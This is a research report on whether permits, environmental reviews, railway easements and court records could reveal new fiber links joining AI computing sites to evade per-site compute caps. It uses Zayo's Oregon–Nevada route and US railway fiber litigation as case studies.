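# Permits, rights-of-way and public works records as evidence of new fiber links between AI computing sites

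## Why the paperwork for new cable matters to limits on AI computing sites

Companies train large AI models in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips and the power and cooling equipment to run them. Researchers have proposed international agreements to restrict such training, which could include a per-site cap, a limit on the computing power allowed at one location. A state could evade the cap by keeping each site under it and connecting the sites with fiber-optic cable so they work as one large site. An inter-site link is a fiber connection with enough capacity for this.

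Anyone laying a long fiber cable normally has to apply for permission from whoever controls each road, railway, river, farm and stretch of public land it crosses. Highway agencies, county offices, railways and utilities therefore hold applications, maps, permits and notices for the cable, often before digging starts. A verifier (the body or state that checks whether parties keep to an agreement) might use those files to find a link between AI computing sites. How well that would work depends on what kind of cable such a link needs and on what each office records.

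### What a link between sites has to carry

A training run repeats one cycle many times. The chips process a batch of data and calculate how each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change. They then pool these proposed changes, called gradients, and update the model. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a proposal for finding undeclared computing through electricity data, explains that the machines usually share a building because they have to exchange updates so often that transfer time matters.

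Two sites can share a training run if each keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of every batch. They exchange gradients over the link before either starts the next batch. Engineers call this data parallelism. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 this way across nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar strategy on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart.

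Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also worked out what the method would need at an extreme scale. In its example, 10 gigawatts of computing is spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fiber, to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each batch takes about 4.8 seconds, so the sites must finish each exchange in about a quarter of a second to keep the slowdown under 5%. Light can travel the length of the network in 24 milliseconds, so distance is a smaller problem than the volume of data. At 16 bits per value, 72 trillion values are about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Sending them in 0.19 seconds requires 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, or about 120 pairs of fibers. The whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, so the expense would not deter anyone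 who could afford the sites.

Real links are smaller. James Deaton, a vice president at Internet2, which runs a national network for US universities, describes one that Internet2 built for AI research with an unnamed industry member. It carries 57.6 terabits per second (Tbps) between two data centers 300 km apart on a single pair of fibers. Once Internet2 connects three more sites, the network will span more than 3,400 km, with a total capacity above 138 Tbps. Deaton does not say whether crews laid new cable for it. They may not have needed to, since an operator can often lease a pair of fibers in an existing cable.

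Newer training methods shrink the requirement much further. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and only then sends an update to the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives figures for a later version, using a model of 5 billion parameters in two data centers and a computing time of one second per step. To keep the chips busy 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needs 198 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3, or 0.84 if the sites send each value in 4 bits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a run of this kind with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which matched the quality of training in one data center. The link need not be very reliable either. Reddy (2026), in *A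 Link Budget for Learning*, simulated long-distance fiber and estimated that a site could miss 2% of the exchanges at little cost, whereas telecom engineers design for 99.999% availability. (Reddy measured that on a toy model of 22,000 parameters, so it may not carry over to large ones.)

The models in these tests are also small, and the required capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Under the same conditions, a trillion-parameter model would need about 40 Tbit/s with data parallelism, around two thirds of the capacity of Internet2's single fiber pair. With Decoupled DiLoCo it would need between 170 and 660 Gbit/s, which would fit in one of the 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s that Epoch AI assumes a fiber pair carries.

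A violator therefore does not always need a new cable, but construction becomes likely if the training run is very large, if the state wants a cable that no outside company operates, or if the sites are in places with little fiber to lease. The last case is fairly common now, because developers increasingly choose sites for their electricity and work out the network afterwards.

### What the verification proposals cover

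Published proposals already treat training split across sites as a problem. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that such training will lose little efficiency, and conclude that rules must cover small data centers as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise verifiers to track chips more than buildings, partly because distributed training will let many data centers act as one. They also suggest limiting the data flowing in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips to a level that lets a model answer users in text but is too low for exchanging gradients.

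*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, if the total bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last criterion is important because Decoupled DiLoCo can train a small model over a link far below 25 Gbit/s, which the bandwidth criterion would miss. Each state would also have to list the connections of its declared clusters in a register and update it at least every 90 days.

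Regulators have already used a networking threshold once. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 Gbit/s of networking bandwidth (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Another order revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

The proposals offer less help with finding undeclared links. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten ways to detect unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers, including data centers that break a networking limit. These include satellite sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence, inspections and reporting by the chips themselves. Scher, Abecassis and their coauthors list eleven ways to locate chips. Neither list includes permits or construction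 records for cable. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, allow for satellite images and open-source information, which could include public permits, but only as a supplement to six stronger layers such as network taps and interviews with staff. Scher and Thiergart mention geophysical sensing of underground construction, but as a way to find hidden data centers.

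The omission would matter little if a verifier could easily find the sites themselves. That is realistic for very large sites, but a low cap pushes a violator toward smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-class chips at about 10 megawatts and cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, so a 10-megawatt load does not by itself identify an AI facility. Evidence about what connects the sites would be more useful to a verifier when the sites are harder to tell from other buildings.

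### The records a new build leaves

Epoch AI expects builders to bury long-distance cable along major highways, with installation costing about $53,000 per kilometer, and warns that the permits for an interstate network would be complex to arrange. That complexity helps a verifier, because each extra permission leaves another file in another office. A build goes through roughly the following steps, though they overlap in practice and their names and rules differ between countries.

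1. Route survey. The builder's engineers, or a design firm, map a path and check what lies beneath it. The builder holds the result as a private business record. Utilities that answered questions about their buried lines, or landowners who let the surveyors in, may hold traces of it.
2. Land rights. The builder looks for a right-of-way, meaning a strip of land such as a road verge or rail corridor, or the legal right to use it for cable. On private land the builder and the owner sign an easement, a right to use the land for a stated purpose, and a land registry or county recorder normally keeps a copy. A railway that rents out space beside its track signs a private contract, which stays with the two parties.
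3. Permits. The builder writes an application, usually with drawings of the route and of the conduit, the buried plastic pipe through which crews pull cable. The highway agency or local authority issues the permit and files both documents. A highway agency's version is often called an encroachment permit. For cable on poles, the builder applies to the pole owner for a pole attachment, and that owner is frequently a private utility.
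4. Environmental review. Consultants working for the builder or the agency study the effects on wildlife, water and archaeological sites. The agency that has to decide holds the study and often publishes it for comment. It may have to finish the review before it can issue a permit, in which case the review comes to light first. Small works along an existing road often need only a brief check.
5. Notice of digging. The excavation contractor sends a locate request, which asks utilities to mark their buried lines. In the United States a notification center logs the request and passes it to the utilities. Elsewhere the street authority or the utilities may hold the notice. It usually comes only days before the digging.
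6. Construction. The contractor keeps daily logs and plans for managing traffic, and shares some of them with the builder. Inspectors from the highway agency write reports of their own, which the agency keeps.
7. As-built drawings. The contractor corrects the plans to show where the cable really went. The builder needs them for repairs and keeps them. The highway agency may demand a copy as a condition of the permit. No other record is as accurate, and none arrives as late.

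Long fiber routes need small buildings as well as a trench, because light fades in fiber and operators amplify it at intervals. Reddy's simulation assumes one amplifier every 80 km. The fiber company Zayo has completed a 622-mile route from Umatilla through Prineville in Oregon to Reno in Nevada. Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* counts 13 amplifier sites on it, or roughly one every 45 miles. Each site needs land and power, and may need a building permit, so it can leave a few records of its own.

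### Picking one link out of ordinary construction

A verifier who collected all these records would find many cables, nearly all of them laid for legitimate purposes. By 2030 Zayo alone intends to build another 15,000 route miles, and it is working with Nvidia on over 8,000 of them, all long-haul (Tomás, *Zayo locks in fiber supply as AI infrastructure demand intensifies*, September 2026). A route mile is one mile of cable path, however many fibers or conduits it holds.

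According to Data Center Frontier, only about 3,000 of the 8,000 miles follow six new routes. The other 5,000 or more are overbuilds, which add capacity along corridors where Zayo already has a network. The 15,000-mile total also includes both kinds. The difference affects the paperwork, because a new route has to go through most of the steps above, while an overbuild may need little digging if the company left an empty conduit in the ground the first time.

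Many of these cables also look just like the ones a verifier would be searching for. The new routes include Atlanta to Ashburn in Virginia, Columbus to Indianapolis, and Las Vegas to Reno, and Zayo chose its corridors because data centers are being built along them. Its customers' demand for long-haul dark fiber (installed fiber that the customer lights with its own equipment) doubled in 2025. A permit for high-capacity cable between two computing regions is therefore weak evidence on its own. It deserves more attention if the cable ends at two sites that are each just under the cap, or if it holds far more fiber than the places along the route could use.

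Records of new digging cannot show the use of cable already in the ground. Zayo, one of many cable owners, has a network of about 224,000 route miles. A state that leases a fiber pair in an existing cable, or orders a company to hand one over, has to install equipment at the two ends and perhaps in the amplifier huts, but it has no reason to apply to a highway agency for a permit. Evidence of such a link would have to come from leases, equipment sales, inspections or informants.

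For cable that does need digging, the worth of a record to a verifier turns on three questions.

Lead time is the time between the first record of a build and either the start of digging or entry into service. A permit application filed a year before service leaves time to ask questions and demand an inspection. A locate request may come only days before digging, though on a long route the cable can still be months from carrying traffic.

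A good record of new cable includes the route, both ends, the owner and the number of conduits or fibers. Many records include less, such as only one county's stretch of the route, filed under a contractor's name instead of the owner's. Very few include the cable's purpose, and an honest application for a commercial cable would look the same as a dishonest one.

A government that cheats on a treaty can avoid or hide this paperwork much more easily than a company that breaks its own country's rules, because the company has to deal with offices it does not control. The government may be able to route the cable over land it owns, exempt its own builders from permits or classify the documents, and its own officials may keep the files that a foreign verifier wants to read.

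## A 434-mile cable from Oregon to Nevada: highway permits and environmental review

Zayo's new route from Umatilla to Reno is a good case for judging how early construction records appear and how much they contain. It is recent, it runs between two regions where companies are adding data centers, and agencies put much of its paperwork online. The best-documented part is the southern 434 miles, from Prineville in central Oregon, across the northeast corner of California, to Reno. Nearly all of this cable lies beside public roads. Zayo needed permission from the federal agencies that manage land along those roads, the highway agencies that run them and, in California, the state's utility regulator.

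### From announcement to completion

The first public trace of the route was an announcement by Zayo in February 2018. The company planned to build about 600 miles of underground dark fiber between Reno and Umatilla, according to Converge Digest's *Zayo to open dark fiber route via Prineville, OR* (2018). Zayo already had an anchor customer, which it described only as "webscale", a trade term for companies that run internet services for huge numbers of users. Jack Waters, Zayo's chief technology officer, said the route would "connect the dots between content companies’ core data center locations". The trade press had therefore reported both ends of the route and its main purpose almost six years before crews started digging in California.

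The earliest dated government letters on the project are from 2020. On January 30, the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the western states, invited tribes to consult on the project. On February 18, it sent scoping letters, which ask what an environmental study should examine, to tribes, wildlife agencies and members of the public who might be interested. Both dates come from the bureau's resulting study, the *Zayo Prineville–Reno Fiber-Optic Project Environmental Assessment* (2022).

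On October 1, 2020, Zayo applied to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's telephone and power companies. Most of the later entries in this table come from the dated list of milestones on the Commission's public web page for the project.

| Date | Event | Months before digging | Months before completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Zayo announces the route | 71 | 93 |
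| February 2020 | The Bureau of Land Management sends scoping letters | 47 | 69 |
| October 2020 | Zayo applies to the California Commission | 39 | 61 |
| March 2021 | The Commission gives notice of an environmental impact report | 34 | 56 |
| March 2022 | The Bureau issues its environmental assessment | 22 | 44 |
| August 2023 | The Commission approves the California section | 5 | 27 |
| November 2023 | The Commission lets construction begin | 2 | 24 |
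| January 2024 | Crews start work in California | 0 | 22 |
| November 2025 | Crews finish | | 0 |

For someone who reads only official websites, the October 2020 application is the safest starting point. It came 39 months before digging and just over five years before completion. People who received the Bureau's letters had another eight months. (The digging date is for California, and crews may have started at a different time in Oregon or Nevada.)

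Much of that lead time was unplanned. In a motion to the Commission, Zayo (2022) said it had to start building by July 2022 to meet its development milestones. Its field surveys had been delayed by the pandemic, wildfires and waits for the state and federal permits needed to conduct them. If Zayo had kept to its schedule, it would have started digging 21 months after the application. The Bureau expected construction to take about ten months, so the line could have been ready 31 months after the application, about half the actual time. A verifier would be wise to plan around the shorter times.

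The survey permits are notable because a route survey usually leaves few official records. Government files may hold records older than the application, both of those permits and of Zayo's earlier consultations with California officials.

Construction took about 22 months in California, more than twice the Bureau's estimate, though the comparison is rough because the estimate covered the Bureau's own land in three states. Archaeology probably accounted for some of the extra time. When the Commission let work begin in November 2023, it kept crews at least 1,000 feet from three archaeological sites, and it cleared the last of those areas a year later.

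The dates of these later clearances also show why a verifier should compare documents. The Commission's web page dates the second notice to proceed (its permission to start work in a given area) to August 10, 2024 and the third to November 21, 2023, which would put the third before the first. The *November 2025 Monthly Summary Report* (2025) by ECORP Consulting, the Commission's environmental consultant, dates them to September 12 and November 21, 2024. ECORP's dates fit the monthly construction reports, so the web page is almost certainly wrong.

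### Who had to agree

The Bureau manages about 93 of the 434 miles, in scattered pieces under five field offices. To lay cable there, Zayo needed a right-of-way grant, which lets its holder use a specific piece of public land for one project over a set period. The Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 authorizes the Bureau to issue these grants. The Bureau must respond to each application by approving it, approving it with conditions or refusing it.

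Before deciding, the Bureau had to study the project's effects under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the main federal law on environmental review. It wrote an environmental assessment, which is shorter than the environmental impact statement used for projects likely to do significant harm, and planned a 30-day comment period. The assessment covered only the Bureau's own land, while the Forest Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service reviewed theirs separately. Anyone tracing the cable through federal records would therefore have to combine several files, and would still have gaps wherever the road crossed private or state land.

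The highway permit covered a much longer continuous stretch. Of the 194 miles in California, 185.6 lie within the corridor of US Route 395, according to the Commission's letter *Approval of Decision granting Zayo Group, LLC a modification* (2023). Another 8.5 miles run along county roads. The California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) controls the highway corridor, so Zayo needed an encroachment permit from it. Federal agencies, tribes and private owners own some of the land under the road, and where the road crosses the Bureau's land, Zayo needed both the Bureau's grant and Caltrans's permit.

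The route crosses almost no private land. In California, the cable leaves the road corridor only once, for 3,000 feet, and stays within five feet of the corridor there. A verifier who searched California's county land registries for easements would have found almost no sign of the 194 miles of cable in the state.

The Commission's approval produced the most informative file. In 1998 the Commission gave Highspeed.com, a predecessor of Zayo, a certificate of public convenience and necessity, which a company needs to build telephone lines and sell service in the state. The certificate allows its holder to install fiber within utility rights-of-way, subject to some limits, without further approval from the Commission. It does not count public roads as utility rights-of-way, so Zayo had to ask the Commission to modify it. That request triggered a review under the California Environmental Quality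 Act (CEQA), the state's counterpart to NEPA, with the Commission as the lead agency. If Zayo had been able to follow a power line instead of a highway, it might not have had to apply to the Commission, and much of the evidence described below would not exist.

People outside these agencies also received the plans through consultation. The Bureau wrote to twelve tribes, including the Pyramid Lake Paiute Tribe and the Klamath Tribes, who asked it to allow trenching as a construction method. Only the Fish and Wildlife Service's office in Bend and California's wildlife department answered the scoping letters. The letters are still useful to a verifier because every recipient had notice of the cable about four years before digging. The agencies and tribes also had people on site later. Zayo planned for monitors from its contractor, Caltrans, the tribes and, on federal land, the Bureau to watch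 the work. These people could describe the trench to an investigator even if somebody removed the documents.

### What the files contain

The route is public in great detail. The Bureau's assessment has a map and a table of every section of its land that the cable would cross. A section is a US land survey unit, roughly one mile square. CEQAnet's *Zayo Prineville-to-Reno Fiber Optic Project*, an entry in California's register of environmental reviews, gives the length, the three counties and the number of amplifier buildings (three). A verifier could have found the project there without knowing about the Commission's page on it.

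Later changes to the route are public too. The Commission approved 22 small changes between August 2024 and August 2025, and all but one moved the cable. One moved a stretch of about a third of a mile, between mileposts 59.74 and 60.06. In other places crews went around cliffs, wetlands, rare plants, a fence and some buried fuel tanks that they had not expected. Comparing these changes with the original map would give an outsider a good idea of the final route. The exact route is in the as-built drawings, which Zayo's contractors were preparing for Caltrans in November 2025.

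According to the Bureau, crews would bury a bundle of three plastic conduits, each 1.25 inches across, about three feet deep and mostly five to eight feet from the edge of the road. In California, the bundle would have four conduits from the border to Davis Creek, six from there to Alturas, and five from Alturas to Standish. Every 2,500 to 3,500 feet there would be a vault, a buried box with its lid at ground level, where technicians can reach the cable and splice it. Signs about 500 feet apart along the road would mark the conduit. An inspector could drive the route and check it against the assessment.

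Extra conduits matter to a verifier because the owner can pull another cable through from the vaults years later, perhaps without a new environmental review. One long-distance cable normally fills one conduit, so most of the bundle may have been empty when crews buried it. (The Bureau explains the additional conduits as "added redundancy".) The files on the first build may then be the only construction records for the later cable. A verifier should treat the number of conduits as a rough measure of how much cable the owner could add out of sight, and ask for inspections of the vaults and amplifier buildings after the first build.

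Once work began, the Commission published a report for every month from February 2024 to November 2025. ECORP attached weekly slides to the last report from Stantec, the firm that handled environmental monitoring for Zayo. The slides list the construction contractor, the number of crews, the mileposts where they would work, and the fire station where they met at 6:30 each morning. Several are marked "Proprietary and Confidential" by Stantec but still appear in the public report. The contractor tested the conduit in the week of November 3, and by November 12 the trade press had reported that Zayo had completed the whole route. A verifier could have used these reports to date the end of construction to within about a week, but not to determine the day the fibers began to carry data.

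The Commission also lists three reports of broken conditions. In the most serious one, drilling fluid escaped into a dry stream bed. A state regulator that records such a spill would probably notice an extra trench, at least while its consultants are on site.

Some material is not public. The Commission notes that a March 2023 letter from Zayo contains confidential information on cultural resources, such as archaeological sites. The information that a verifier of inter-site links would most want is absent altogether.

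### Fibers, customers and purpose

A verifier would want to know how many fibers the cable holds, how much data it can carry and who uses it. None of this is in the Commission's project page, its approval letter, Zayo's motion or ECORP's last report. The Bureau's construction description gives the conduits' diameter and the vaults' dimensions but not the number of fibers. The trade press article *Zayo Finishes Inland Route to Pacific Northwest* (Telecom Ramblings, 2025) mentions only "high-count" fiber and multiple conduits.

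The omission makes sense because the Bureau's list of issues consists of plants, wetlands, animals, cultural sites and tribal values. A cable with 24 fibers needs the same trench as one with 864 and does the same harm to animals such as sage-grouse.

An outsider cannot work out a link's capacity from the trench. Even Epoch AI's extreme example needed only about 240 fibers between neighboring sites. Compute Law Blog's *Long haul and middle mile fiber for AI data centers*, a guide by the law graduate student Junde Liu, puts ordinary cables on earlier routes at 864 or 1,728 fibers, and notes that manufacturers have announced cables with several thousand. The smallest of these has more than three times the fibers in Epoch AI's example. A permit for a single ordinary cable could therefore be for an inter-site link of almost any size.

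The stated purpose is no better guide. The Bureau's assessment gives the goal as improving rural broadband in the three states and providing towns such as Lakeview, Alturas and Susanville with a second connection in case fire or storms cut the first. The Commission's page attributes the same aim to Zayo. Zayo's 2022 motion emphasizes jobs and investment in a neglected area and does not mention data centers, although four years earlier the company had told the trade press about its webscale customer and the data centers it would connect. When the route was finished, Converge Digest's *Zayo Completes 622-Mile AI-Ready Umatilla–Prineville–Reno Route* (2025) described it as a link between AI and cloud hubs, and Telecom Ramblings attributed the route's scale to AI companies' demand for bandwidth.

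These accounts can all be true. A bundle of conduits has room for both a technology company's fibers and a local internet provider's, and the route received federal money from a program for "middle mile" networks, which connect regions but do not reach homes. Compute Law Blog notes that the legal definition of middle-mile infrastructure includes connections to data centers. Still, Zayo had good reason to emphasize rural service when it wrote to officials whose job was to promote it, and a builder with something to hide would have the same reason. The most direct evidence of the commercial purpose came from Zayo's own publicity. Without the 2018 announcement, a reader of the permit files would have seen a rural broadband project with spare capacity. Companies announce their routes to attract customers, but a state evading a per-site cap would not announce its own.

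The federal assessment is also misleading about where the line ends. It has the project starting in Prineville, because the proposal before the Bureau started there, but the complete route starts in Umatilla, about 190 miles further north. Zayo mentioned this in its motion, so someone who read both files would have found the real end point. A verifier testing whether a cable joins two computing sites could easily miss one of them by relying on a single agency's map.

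### California's exemption partway through

California changed its rules while the Commission was still studying the project. Senate Bill 156, which the governor signed in July 2021, set up a state program for middle-mile broadband and exempted certain fiber projects from CEQA. To qualify, a project has to meet five conditions:

- It lies in an area that the Commission has identified as part of the planned state network.
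- It runs along a public road's right-of-way or within 30 feet of it.
- The builder buries the cable and restores the surface, or hangs it along an existing line of utility poles.
- The approval includes measures to protect the environment, with monitors present during construction.
- The builder agrees to follow local permit conditions and other state and federal laws.

In March 2022, the Commission identified US 395 as one of the network's routes, and Zayo asked for the exemption the next month. Under the law, the exemption depended only on location, so Zayo's private cable along the same road could qualify even though it would not be part of the state network and the state was not paying for it.

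Zayo wanted to save the three to four months that it estimated the rest of the environmental review would take. The Commission's draft environmental impact report was nearly ready, but under CEQA the Commission would have had to invite comments on it for at least 45 days, answer them in writing and prepare a final version. Zayo argued that comments would add little because nobody had protested against the application or asked to take part in the case.

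The Commission granted the exemption, but its decision came in August 2023, about a year later than Zayo had hoped. The draft report, which Zayo had expected in July 2022, came out in June 2023. Skipping the comment period may still have saved a few months at the end, but the study was delayed by far longer than that.

The exemption removed little information from the public record. On the *Zayo SB156 exemption report cover page*, the Commission explained that it would issue no final report and would use the draft to show that the project met the conditions for exemption. The protective measures in the draft became conditions of the approval, which led to the monthly construction reports. But the public lost the chance to comment on the draft and to read the Commission's answers. A verifier therefore lost a way to ask questions on the record, such as who the customers are, and perhaps to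 get a reply.

The next exempt project may leave a much less detailed public record. The Commission had a draft to publish only because it had started work before the law changed, and officials have less reason to write one for a project that qualifies from the beginning. The builder must still notify affected public agencies in writing and give notice to the public in the area, and officials must still set protective measures and require monitors. A verifier could learn from these records that a cable is coming and roughly where, but might not get the detailed route description found in the Prineville file.

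### Shorter federal reviews

The federal government has also been trying to speed up its permitting. Under the MOBILE NOW Act of 2018, an agency has 270 days to grant or refuse a complete application to put communications equipment on federal land. The Bureau added this deadline to its regulations in 2024. According to Compute Law Blog, the deadline does not override NEPA, and agencies must finish the environmental review before granting a right-of-way. An environmental assessment often takes more than a year, and an impact statement two years or longer.

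The Prineville case supports this. The Act was already in force when the Bureau sent its scoping letters, and the assessment appeared 25 months later. Some rural electric cooperatives reported similar waits, of a year or more, for the Forest Service to review permits, even for projects on existing poles, according to a 2024 law review article cited by Compute Law Blog. The blog also reports that another company, Vero Fiber Networks, needed grants from three of the Bureau's districts, separate permits from the Forest Service and the Bureau of Reclamation, and an authorization from Nevada for its 450-mile dark fiber route from Reno to Las Vegas. In guidance last reviewed in May 2026, the blog advises developers to expect 18 months or more for projects on Bureau or Forest Service land.

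Reviews have become much faster for another group of projects, those with federal funding. *Permitting Update* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that these reviews used to take roughly six months and can now take two weeks or less. Veneeth Iyengar, who runs Louisiana's broadband office, said his state gets a federal answer an average of six days after submitting a review. Louisiana has received more than 55,000 of these answers.

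Agencies can move this fast when they do not have to write a full study. NEPA lets them define categorical exclusions, which are classes of minor work that normally need neither an assessment nor an impact statement. Laying cable in ground already disturbed by road building can qualify. Whatever form the reviews in Louisiana take, an answer within six days leaves no time for a comment period like the 30-day one the Bureau planned in the Prineville case.

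The Louisiana figure does not apply directly to a cable like Zayo's, because it comes from a program that mainly connects homes and businesses, while a long-distance route across the West needs grants of federal land. The figure also excludes the time builders spend preparing a submission. Finding one suspicious cable among 55,000 reviews in a single state would be hard, even if every record were public.

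Faster federal review would not have allowed digging to start earlier in the Prineville case, at least in California, because the Commission approved the project 17 months after the Bureau issued its assessment. Lead time falls sharply only if all the slow approvals speed up. California's exemption and the federal changes could together speed them up for a future cable beside a highway.

On October 25, 2023, as a last step before digging in California, Zayo asked the Commission for permission to start work. It received permission 33 days later and began in January. If the earlier reviews took only days and the highway agency also moved quickly, the first public record might appear about three months before digging instead of 39 months.

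Most of the warning time would then come from construction. The Bureau estimated that Zayo's cable would take ten months to build, and the California section took 22. Compute Law Blog reports that Zayo broke ground on a 649-mile line from Dallas to El Paso in April 2025 and that its federal grant requires it to finish by December 2026, 20 months later. A verifier could therefore still expect one to two years between the first record of a route this long and its entry into service, compared with five years for Prineville to Reno. More crews working at once could shorten this time.

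As environmental studies get shorter, a verifier would also depend more on records held by highway agencies and pole owners. In September 2026 Virginia's broadband officials named utility poles and rights-of-way as their biggest delays, and an official at the same event said the bottleneck had moved from federal review to poles, road permits and local approvals for towers. Few highway agencies or pole owners run a public web page for each cable, as the California Commission did for this one.

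## US railways and utility poles: records held by private owners

Like a highway agency, a railroad or an electricity company can offer a cable builder a continuous path between towns under one owner's control. But the paperwork usually passes between two companies, and neither has to publish it. Outsiders in the United States have learned about it mainly when the companies or their neighbors went to court.

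### How railroads sold space for fiber

Long-distance telephone companies began burying fiber beside railway tracks in the mid-1980s. Sprint bought the right to do so from about 40 railroads, which together operated in every state of the continental US, as the federal appeals judge Richard Posner wrote in 2001. The network companies Qwest, Level 3 and WilTel also signed agreements with railroads, paid them and buried cable in their corridors, according to Kinsella Media's *Current and Former Owners of Land Next to or Under Railroad Rights* (2013), a court-approved notice to landowners.

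Some of the railroads selling access for fiber owned the land under their tracks outright, but many had only an easement, and the neighboring landowner still owned the ground. *Right-of-Way Rights, Wrongs and Remedies* (Ackerson 2003) explains that easements from the nineteenth century often covered railroad purposes only. Courts held long ago that a railroad with such an easement could put up telegraph wires to run its own trains, but needed the landowner's consent for a telegraph line that served the public. Landowners argued that fiber for a telephone company was the same kind of use as a public telegraph line.

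Ackerson was a lawyer for the landowners, but some of his best evidence came from the railroads and AT&T. A 1983 study for the railroads' trade association concluded that the right to admit uses such as a cable often belonged to the adjacent landowner. A 1987 AT&T memorandum called the company's own legal position "precarious". The chief fiber negotiator at CSX, one of the largest US railroads, answered "We had no rights" when a lawyer asked what rights below ground CSX could pass on if it did not own the land.

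The telephone companies denied wrongdoing and maintained that the railroads could give them access without anyone else's permission. Most of the useful records come from cases that ended in settlements, so the records do not show who was right.

The dispute matters to a verifier because it determines which records exist. If a railroad can sell access alone, its contract with the cable company may be the only record of land rights for hundreds of miles of route. If landowners also have to agree, the cable company needs an easement from each of them, and county offices should have copies. In the 1980s the companies generally did not ask the landowners, so the counties had no easements to file.

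### How long the dispute took to surface

By 1998 an Indiana court was hearing a landowners' case against AT&T. The best-known case began in 1999, when landowners in Illinois sued Sprint and the Union Pacific railroad, according to Lightwave's *Another bubble fallout*. By then the earliest cables had been in the ground for more than ten years. Ackerson writes that landowners were often surprised to learn about them, which is understandable, since the crews worked in a corridor the railroad already occupied.

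Sorting out the claims took much longer. In July 2003 a judge gave preliminary approval to a nationwide settlement in which Sprint, Qwest, Level 3 and WilTel would pay $142.5 million to an estimated 360,000 landowners (Photonics Media, *Judge OKs Fiber Optic Lawsuit Settlement*, 2003). The next year, an appeals court opinion by Judge Terence Evans in *Smith v. Sprint Communications Co.* (2004) reversed the decision to treat all the landowners as one group. *Fager v CenturyLink Communications* (2016), a later appeals ruling, explains that courts kept rejecting nationwide groups because railroads had acquired their corridors over more than a century, in 48 states with different laws on what an easement allows.

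The lawyers then worked state by state, and by March 2013 they had reached settlements in 29 states and proposed them in 12 more. A 2014 settlement in Texas covered some 60,000 landowners along 3,200 miles, according to PR Newswire's *60,000 Texas Landowners To Benefit From Class Action Settlement* (2014). Arizona's settlement did not receive preliminary approval until 2018, according to Kinsella Media's *Current and Former Owners of Land Next to or Under Railroad Rights* (2018). The first companies had started digging more than 30 years earlier.

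One dispute surfaced much earlier. Norfolk Southern, another large railroad, gave its subsidiary T-Cubed the right to lay fiber along its tracks. Timothy Elzinga, who owned property beside the line, objected after T-Cubed announced that it could install conduit there, according to a 2002 appeals ruling by Judge Diane Wood. When the district court issued its *Entry on All Pending Motions*, T-Cubed had laid only some of its cable, along a network that bordered the land of about 58,000 owners.

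Elzinga could object early because T-Cubed had publicized its plans. The 1980s are probably the better guide to how long neighbors would take to notice a secret link between sites.

### What the settlements put on record

The settlements gave the telephone companies the easements they had never obtained and created public records of cable that had previously appeared mainly in private contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Easement Deed by Court Order in Settlement of Landowner Action* (2012), for example, is a single deed that the companies could file in each county the cable passed through, with a list of the affected parcels attached. The list would give the owner's name and address, the tax parcel number, and the township and section, where available.

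Someone who collected the lists from every county could put the parcels in order and see which rail line the cable followed. The 2013 landowners' notice also gave a website and phone number where people could find out when a company had installed fiber in a particular corridor. Together these would have provided both a route and a date, which most construction records don't include in one place.

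The deed's easement extends up to ten feet on each side of the cable as it lay on April 27, 2012, but the deed includes no map or coordinates to show where that was, so an inspector would have to look for the marker posts. The deed grants the easement to "whichever of" the four companies had put that corridor into the settlement, so it does not identify the owner. The parcel lists also have gaps, because the settlement left out land belonging to governments, tribes and any owner who chose not to take part.

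The term that causes the most trouble for a verifier allows later construction. The company may add cables within the easement, and may sell or lease its rights to others, without new permission from the landowner. If it laid a second cable on the same line in 2027, the county might have no new document to file. The company would still need an agreement with the railroad wherever the railroad kept its rights in the corridor, but that agreement is private.

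New equipment buildings are harder to add unnoticed. The deed permits none beyond those that stood in April 2012, and those can be enlarged by no more than 25%. A new cable that needed more space for amplifiers might therefore require land outside the easement, and buying or leasing that land could leave a record.

The deed also discloses that two of the carriers, MCI and Sprint, shared a cable system called LightNet under a private agreement dated September 1991. The court had to mention the agreement so that MCI could keep using its share. Knowing about such sharing would help a verifier, but the deed disclosed it 21 years after the agreement.

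### Crossing a railway

Most long cables have to cross a railway, even if they never run alongside one. The builder normally applies to the railroad, which checks the plans for safety and charges a fee. Railroads in Virginia had their own procedures for broadband cables before the state passed a law about them, according to facts that a federal judge accepted for the purposes of an early ruling in *Assn of Am. R.R. v. Hudson* (2024).

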